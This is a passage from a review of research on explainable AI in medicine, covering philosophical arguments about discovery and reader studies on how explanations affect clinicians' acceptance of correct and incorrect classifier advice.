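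These arguments are mainly about using a classifier's predictions. Eamon Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) addresses when a pattern can be endorsed as part of a field's knowledge. He separates how scientists arrive at a hypothesis from how they justify it. Scientists can use a network that nobody understands to decide where to look, provided that the evidence for the resulting claim comes from elsewhere. In one of his examples, from knot theory, a network indicated that two sets of properties were related. Mathematicians used its behaviour to form a conjecture, then proved a theorem with a proof that does not depend on the network.

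The tumour-adipose feature fits this account well because the evidence for it now comes from pathologists' scores and patients' deaths rather than the survival model.

Duede's argument is less helpful when nobody can state a hypothesis. Pierson and colleagues have a network that predicts pain, but no named sign for a radiologist to measure. One could treat the network's score as a reading from an instrument and test claims about the score itself, such as whether it predicts later pain or who benefits from surgery. That could justify using the score, but it would add little to what radiologists know about the knee, and each new version of the network would need testing again.

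In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that scientists' ability to understand the world through a model is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. In her view, a model's complexity does not in itself prevent understanding, because people can learn from a computer model without knowing every detail of how its code works. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier, which is supported by extensive research connecting the appearance of moles to disease. She contrasts it with a network that predicted sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Its developers proposed a biological explanation, but there was little independent evidence for one, and grooming or the choice of photograph could account for the result.

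Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have objected that scientists need to understand more of the model itself to explain anything with it. In the skin cancer example, research on moles establishes that their appearance can reveal cancer, but not that a particular classifier uses the relevant parts of that appearance. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues found skin cancer classifiers that also responded to the colour of the surrounding skin and the tint of the photograph. A defender of Sullivan could count such findings as evidence that strengthens or weakens the link. But researchers can get that evidence only by learning something about what the classifier computes, so complexity makes the link harder to establish even if it is not the basic problem.

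## How explanations change what experts accept

An explanation can make an expert more willing to accept a classifier's output whether or not the output is right. Researchers measure this effect in reader studies, where specialists judge images with known correct answers, sometimes with a classifier's advice and sometimes with an explanation of that advice as well. Most of these studies are about diagnosing familiar diseases, but they offer some evidence of how experts might treat an unfamiliar pattern.

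### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

A reader study needs cases where the classifier's advice is right and cases where it is wrong, and researchers have to score the two separately. For example, if a radiologist chooses between two diagnoses for each of 100 X-rays and the classifier's advice is right for 80 of them, researchers would score the radiologist's choices on those 80 separately from the choices on the other 20.

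| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Correct diagnoses | 70 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

The explanation raises average accuracy by eight points, even though the radiologist now accepts 14 errors instead of 10. The radiologist also agrees with the classifier 86 times instead of 70, and would probably report trusting it more. But the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which determines how strong the evidence from an expert's acceptance is, falls from 1.5 to about 1.3. If the classifier had been wrong half the time, the same explanation would have lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 60%.

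A radiologist who agrees with the advice might have reached the same diagnosis alone, so agreement does not show influence. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed recording the expert's judgement before and after the advice. Their two measures are how often people switch to correct advice after starting out wrong, and how often they keep a correct initial answer when the advice is wrong.

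Many studies cannot produce these numbers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases with correct advice, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, 15 pathologists assessed explanations of prostate cancer grading in a questionnaire. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven medical imaging studies and found that reported trust was higher with explanations in four of them, though higher trust is desirable only if the advice is reliable.

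### Dermatologists and melanoma

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, measured accuracy, trust and agreement with wrong advice in one experiment. Their classifier, a concept bottleneck model, looks for established signs such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, and predicts melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. Its explanation lists the signs and outlines where they are.

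The study had 116 clinicians diagnose images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases: without help, with the classifier's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and its explanation. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised accuracy to only 73.2%, which was not a significant improvement, but it increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the classifier by about 18%.

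Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the classifier's wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards. This increase was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9. Clinicians' agreement with all diagnoses rose from 77.1% to 79.5%.

If the classifier was right for 81% of the images, as it was on the test set, we estimate from these figures that clinicians' agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to 82% with explanations. A clinician's agreement therefore multiplied the odds that a diagnosis was correct by about 1.3 without explanations and 1.2 with them. That difference is too small to show that the explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped clinicians tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

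In the group's follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each. Accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the classifier's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with an explanation. The researchers suggest that accuracy may have improved in this study but not the earlier one because the classifier was more accurate, participants had fewer other tasks, and the explanation showed only the sign that the classifier was most confident about.

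Some of the improvement could also come from seeing the images a second time, because the dermatologists always saw them first without explanations and then with explanations. The researchers consider this unlikely because earlier studies found that physicians remember medical images poorly. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown whether a second look alone improves results.

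Dermatologists' eyes paused more often on images when they disagreed with the classifier. Without explanations, they paused an average of 19.6 times when they disagreed and 14.2 times when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. Experts may therefore give the least scrutiny to a wrong diagnosis that matches their first impression. However, disagreement may not have caused the extra pauses, because difficult images could lead to both.

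### Deliberately biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested more directly whether explanations help experts notice a shortcut. They showed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Participants judged two cases without advice, three with advice from a standard model, and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw explanations.

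One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the explanations were heat maps, and that those for biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician who looked at such a map had a visible reason to doubt the model's advice.

Participants were 73.0% accurate without advice. Advice from the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. Advice from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps. Heat maps therefore appeared to recover 2.3 points when the advice was biased, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have been smaller than the 11.3-point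 loss.

The participants were not radiologists, who might have found it stranger that a heat map for pneumonia marked bone. But the result agrees with earlier experiments on unsuspected shortcuts, in which heat maps made people more hesitant but they still did not reject a defective classifier.

### Boxes and example images

The type of explanation can also affect what experts accept. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each participant. Some participants saw a box drawn around the relevant part of the X-ray. Others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, much like a prototype. Radiologists on the team prepared both kinds of explanation, so the study tested well-made explanations rather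 than a real classifier's output.

These are the percentages of cases that participants diagnosed correctly:

| Advice | Box | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Overall, participants who saw boxes diagnosed about 76% of cases correctly, compared with about 71% for those who saw examples. This difference came entirely from cases where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly, and only about a quarter of the diagnoses were correct.

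Lack of knowledge does not explain all of these mistakes. One X-ray showed a collapsed left lung. When the advice said so and a box marked the area, 74 of 77 participants gave the correct diagnosis. When the advice said pneumonia and included a box, only 4 of 19 did. Most physicians could apparently recognize the collapsed lung once it was pointed out.

Participants also adopted advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. But the type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they said the advice was or how confident they felt, so experts may not notice how an explanation has influenced them. The study had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either type was better than none.

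### Results from other specialties

Other reader studies have also found that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice and little from the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

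An AI assistant can greatly help or mislead experts even when their average accuracy changes little. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review of AI for liver cancer, discusses an experiment by Kiani and colleagues in which 11 pathologists used an AI assistant. Their average accuracy rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%. The assistant multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.289 when it was right and by 0.253 when it was wrong. If a pathologist working alone had a 90% chance of diagnosing a case correctly, that chance would rise to about 97% when the assistant was right and fall to about 69% when it was wrong.

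*An interactive and explainable AI approach to improve human-machine teaming* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cytology, the examination of individual cells, built around the way pathologists work. The system groups the cells on a slide by appearance and uses explicit rules to predict the cancer's subtype from the mix of groups. Pathologists can inspect the cells in each group. The system was 87.5% accurate for uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, and 93.1% accurate for cervical cancer.

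An earlier version, *An Interpretable Algorithm for Uveal Melanoma Subtyping from Whole Slide Cytology Images* (2021), left the effect on trust and treatment decisions to future work. In the 2026 user study, pathologists gave positive feedback and particularly liked that the system followed standard diagnostic procedure. This is evidence that they would be willing to use it, but it does not show that they would notice a wrong prediction, which would come with the same familiar display.

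Doctors usually determine the subtype of a uveal melanoma by measuring gene activity. A pathologist who accepts the system's prediction is therefore accepting a link between cell appearance and genetics that is not part of routine diagnosis. Researchers could test that acceptance by replacing the cells shown in the explanation with groups of cells unrelated to the subtype and checking whether pathologists still find the explanation reasonable.

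### Why experts accept wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations make wrong predictions more convincing. One is that experts read a familiar finding into a vague display. Chanda and colleagues give the example of a heat map that marks the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist looks there, finds a real sign of melanoma and assumes the classifier used it. But the classifier may have responded to something else in the same place, such as a surgical pen mark.

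The melanoma studies did not test this account, because their explanations named the signs. To test it directly, researchers could ask dermatologists to write down which feature they think the classifier used in a marked area, then remove that feature from the image and check whether the classifier's output changes.

Experts may also treat a plausible explanation as a faithful one. When clinicians and the classifier both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the classifier slightly more if it had listed the same signs they had (a correlation of 0.23). Such overlap is some evidence that the classifier bases its diagnoses on sensible signs, but the evidence is weak if those diagnoses don't depend on the explanation.

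The two melanoma studies differ in this respect. The 2024 classifier computes its diagnosis from the signs it lists. For the eye-tracking study, Chanda and colleagues added a separate output for the diagnosis so that they could also train on images without labelled signs. This improved the classifier, but a sign in the explanation need not have contributed to the diagnosis. A dermatologist would see much the same kind of explanation from either version.

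A third possibility is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested this with a nutrition app and 30 participants. Explanations that contained no information produced similar levels of trust to real ones. The participants were not specialists judging images, but a similar study could easily be run in radiology, using heat maps from a different patient's X-ray. If the wrong map increased acceptance as much as the correct one, the increase could not come from what the map revealed about the classifier.

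The melanoma study provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. The classifier displayed its confidence next to each explanation, but clinicians' average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when its confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low. The clinicians do not seem to have used the displayed confidence to decide how far to trust a particular diagnosis.

### Why experts might reject a real pattern

The opposite error is to reject a genuine pattern because it does not match any known sign. There is much less evidence about this, and most of it is indirect.

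*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with users about three kinds of explanation for a system that determines how far a cancer has spread. Users most trusted the explanation that followed clinical reasoning, and an abstract display often undermined their trust. An ophthalmologist might react similarly to a classifier that uses an unfamiliar but real property of the retina. But the abstract display also lowered confidence when users detected errors in the system's overall decisions, so some of the distrust was justified. The interviews don't show how often users rejected correct results merely because the explanation looked strange.

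For harmless moles in the 2024 melanoma study, greater overlap between the clinicians' explanations and the classifier's was not associated with greater trust. The researchers suspect that an odd label was responsible. The classifier often explained why a mole was harmless by calling it a "melanoma simulator", meaning that it resembles a melanoma. One dermatologist had used that label for most of the harmless moles in the training data, but many participants disagreed with it. Because the label reflected one person's habit, this is not a case of experts rejecting a discovery.

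Prinster and colleagues provide a clearer example of experts rejecting correct advice, although it concerns a known sign. One X-ray showed a rib fracture, which is often hard to see. When the advice correctly named the fracture, 45 of 70 participants who saw a box showing where to look made the right diagnosis, compared with 42 of 91 who saw an example image of another patient's fracture. Many physicians apparently did not accept a fracture that they could not find themselves, and the example image helped less than the box. The difference appeared in one case out of eight, so it could be partly chance.

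Physicians would find an unfamiliar pattern even harder to accept, because they wouldn't know what to look for. When they doubt a rib fracture, they know to look inside the box for a break in the bone. Rejecting an unfamiliar pattern might be reasonable at the time, but it could still be wrong.

Developers can also exclude real patterns before any expert is involved, since a concept bottleneck model cannot reveal a sign missing from its list of concepts. Chanda and colleagues accept that limitation for melanoma, where clinicians need explanations they can check.

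### Remedies that researchers have tested

A remedy should make experts reject more wrong advice without making them reject as much correct advice. If it only makes them more sceptical of all advice, they accept fewer errors but also reject more advice that is correct.

A common suggestion is to ask experts for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the advice less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first seems to have made them more committed to it rather than better at judging the advice.

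Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) gave 199 online participants a nutrition task and compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide before seeing the advice or wait for it. These designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that chose between systems by asking doctors which they preferred could easily pick one that makes them more likely to accept wrong advice.

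Having experts look at an image before they see the model's advice probably has no effect unless they also commit to an answer. Prinster and colleagues had participants open each X-ray before the advice appeared but did not ask them to record a diagnosis first. Only about a quarter reached the correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong.

Explanations can also include evidence against a model's answer. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) tested this in fact-checking by having a language model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People accepted the model's mistakes less often than when they saw only one side, but they did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine. Researchers could similarly test whether the supporting and contradicting images that Banik and colleagues select help pathologists catch more of a classifier's errors.

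*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 participants in which counterfactual images did better than two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and higher trust could be good or bad depending on whether the classifier was right.

Researchers can use seeded errors, mistakes they insert on purpose, to measure how well experts detect bad advice. Seeded errors might also teach experts to look for bad advice, but the timing seems to matter. Mahsan Nourani, Joanie King and Eric Ragan (2020) had people review an image classifier with explanations, and varied when the classifier's errors appeared. People who knew the subject trusted the classifier less throughout if they saw errors early, but adjusted their trust better over time if they saw correct results first. Novices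 relied on it too much because they could not recognize the errors. Experts facing an unknown pattern may have similar trouble recognizing errors.

*Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) proposes combining several doctors' decisions. A simple calculation shows when this should work. If each doctor independently accepts advice with probability p, the probability that at least two of three accept it is

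3p²(1 − p) + p³

Suppose each of three doctors accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. The majority then accepts about 90% of right advice and 35% of wrong advice, both improvements. But if each doctor accepts 68% of wrong advice, as clinicians did in the 2024 melanoma study when they had explanations, the majority accepts about 76% of it. Voting reduces errors that each doctor makes less than half the time, but increases those that each makes more often than that. Doctors who see the same persuasive explanation are also unlikely to make their mistakes independently, so a vote would help less than this calculation suggests.

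### From known diagnoses to new patterns

Most of this research tests advice about known diagnoses, and few studies test whether experts accept a new pattern. New patterns are probably harder to judge. A radiologist can check doubtful advice about pneumonia against their own reading of the X-ray, but they have no such reading for a pattern no one has described, and researchers may not know the correct answer for years.

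An error can also spread further when a field endorses an artefact than when a doctor accepts wrong advice. The doctor's error harms one patient, and the next case is another chance to notice the problem. The field may include the artefact in textbooks and use it to label the data for future classifiers.

Researchers could still run a direct test by collecting features that outcomes have confirmed but most specialists have not yet heard of, as was once true of the tumour-adipose feature, and mixing them with planted artefacts. Specialists would judge each one with or without an explanation, and the researchers would count how many of each kind the specialists accepted. The test would need many patterns as well as many specialists, because a hundred pathologists rejecting the same planted artefact would reveal little about how often experts would accept other artefacts.
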